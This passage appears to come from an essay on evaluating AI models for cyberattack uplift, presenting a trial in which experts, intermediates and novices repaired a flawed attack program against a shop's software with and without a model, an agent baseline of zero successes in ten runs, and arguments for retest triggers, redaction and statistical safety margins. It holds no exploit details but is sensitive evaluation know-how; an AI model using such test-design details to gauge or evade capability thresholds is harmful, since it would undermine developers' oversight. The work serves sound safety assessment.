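| Assumed finisher | One person working alone with a copy of the shop's software, tested at three skill levels |
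| Help allowed | Search engines and public software, but no AI model |
| Time and cost | Limit of 50 hours; median time to finish was 1 hour for experts and 22 hours for intermediates; no spending beyond an ordinary computer |
| Success by skill group | Experts 19 of 20; intermediates 8 of 20; novices 0 of 20 |
| Comparison without AI | Experts 18 of 20, with a median of 40 hours; intermediates 2 of 20; novices 0 of 20; tools as of October 2026 |
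| Repair by the model as an agent | 0 of 10 runs, each with a budget of US$20 |
| Uncertainty | Intermediates gained 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 52; the true success rate could be as high as 17% for novices and 31% for the agent; only one program tested |
| New test | Within six months, or earlier after any of the events listed below |

Intermediates probably gained, which is relevant to Microsoft's High level, but someone still has to decide whether a 30-point gain is "meaningful" and whether attacks on this kind of shop are disruptive enough. The agent results don't show that the model meets OpenAI's Critical level, but ten failed runs with one program can't rule it out either.

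None of the 20 people in the novices' row could consult a model, so their failure can't support a claim that the model is safe to offer to novices. To make that claim, the developer would have to test another group of novices who can use the model.

A developer should specify which events call for a new test. The Preparedness Framework already covers unexpected improvements from updates and significant changes to how people can use a model, such as permission to train it further or the release of its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). For incomplete artifacts, the developer should add better agent tools, a large fall in the price of running the model, and the release of another company's model that can repair the first model's outputs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before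 release, which are natural times to repeat the test.

A published version of the report can say that the program had one fatal fault and that experts corrected it in about an hour, but it should not identify the fault, the correction or any unpatched flaw in real software. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to redact its public findings for safety. An outside reviewer with access to the full report could confirm that nothing redacted changes the conclusion.

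### The safety margin for a near-miss

With a safety margin, a developer acts before it has proof that a model has reached a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and on September 1 it concluded that the model did meet the threshold. If it had waited for that finding, it would have lost more than three weeks of preparation.

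The EU Code calls for developers to set margins that account for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that work less well than expected, but it doesn't specify how large the margins should be. For an incomplete artifact, a margin based on completed steps, such as acting when a model finishes 80% of an attack, would have the same weakness as proportional credit.

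A better margin uses the upper end of the uncertainty range. Suppose a developer's threshold counts a model as acting alone if it succeeds in at least 10% of runs. The shop agent's observed success rate is zero, but its true rate could be as high as 31%, so the developer can't rule out that the model has reached 10%. If the developer ran 72 independent attempts and all failed, the upper limit would fall to 5%, and the developer could rule it out. More testing shrinks the margin, which gives the developer a reason to test more.

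Applied mechanically, this rule would catch every weak model that had been through only ten runs, so it helps to look at how the runs failed. Ten outputs of nonsense, from a model that also fails much easier tasks, are good grounds for concluding that the model is far from the threshold. If the runs instead produce ten programs that each need one correction, that conclusion isn't justified, and the developer should apply the stronger safeguards provisionally while it gives the agent a larger budget and has experts examine what it still gets wrong.

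Provisional safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop such work, including that of people defending their own systems. A developer that imposes a margin should therefore say in advance what result would remove it. For the shop program, that could be 72 failed agent runs across a random sample of tasks, at a budget a real attacker might spend, together with an expert's finding that the agent repeatedly fails to correct the remaining faults.
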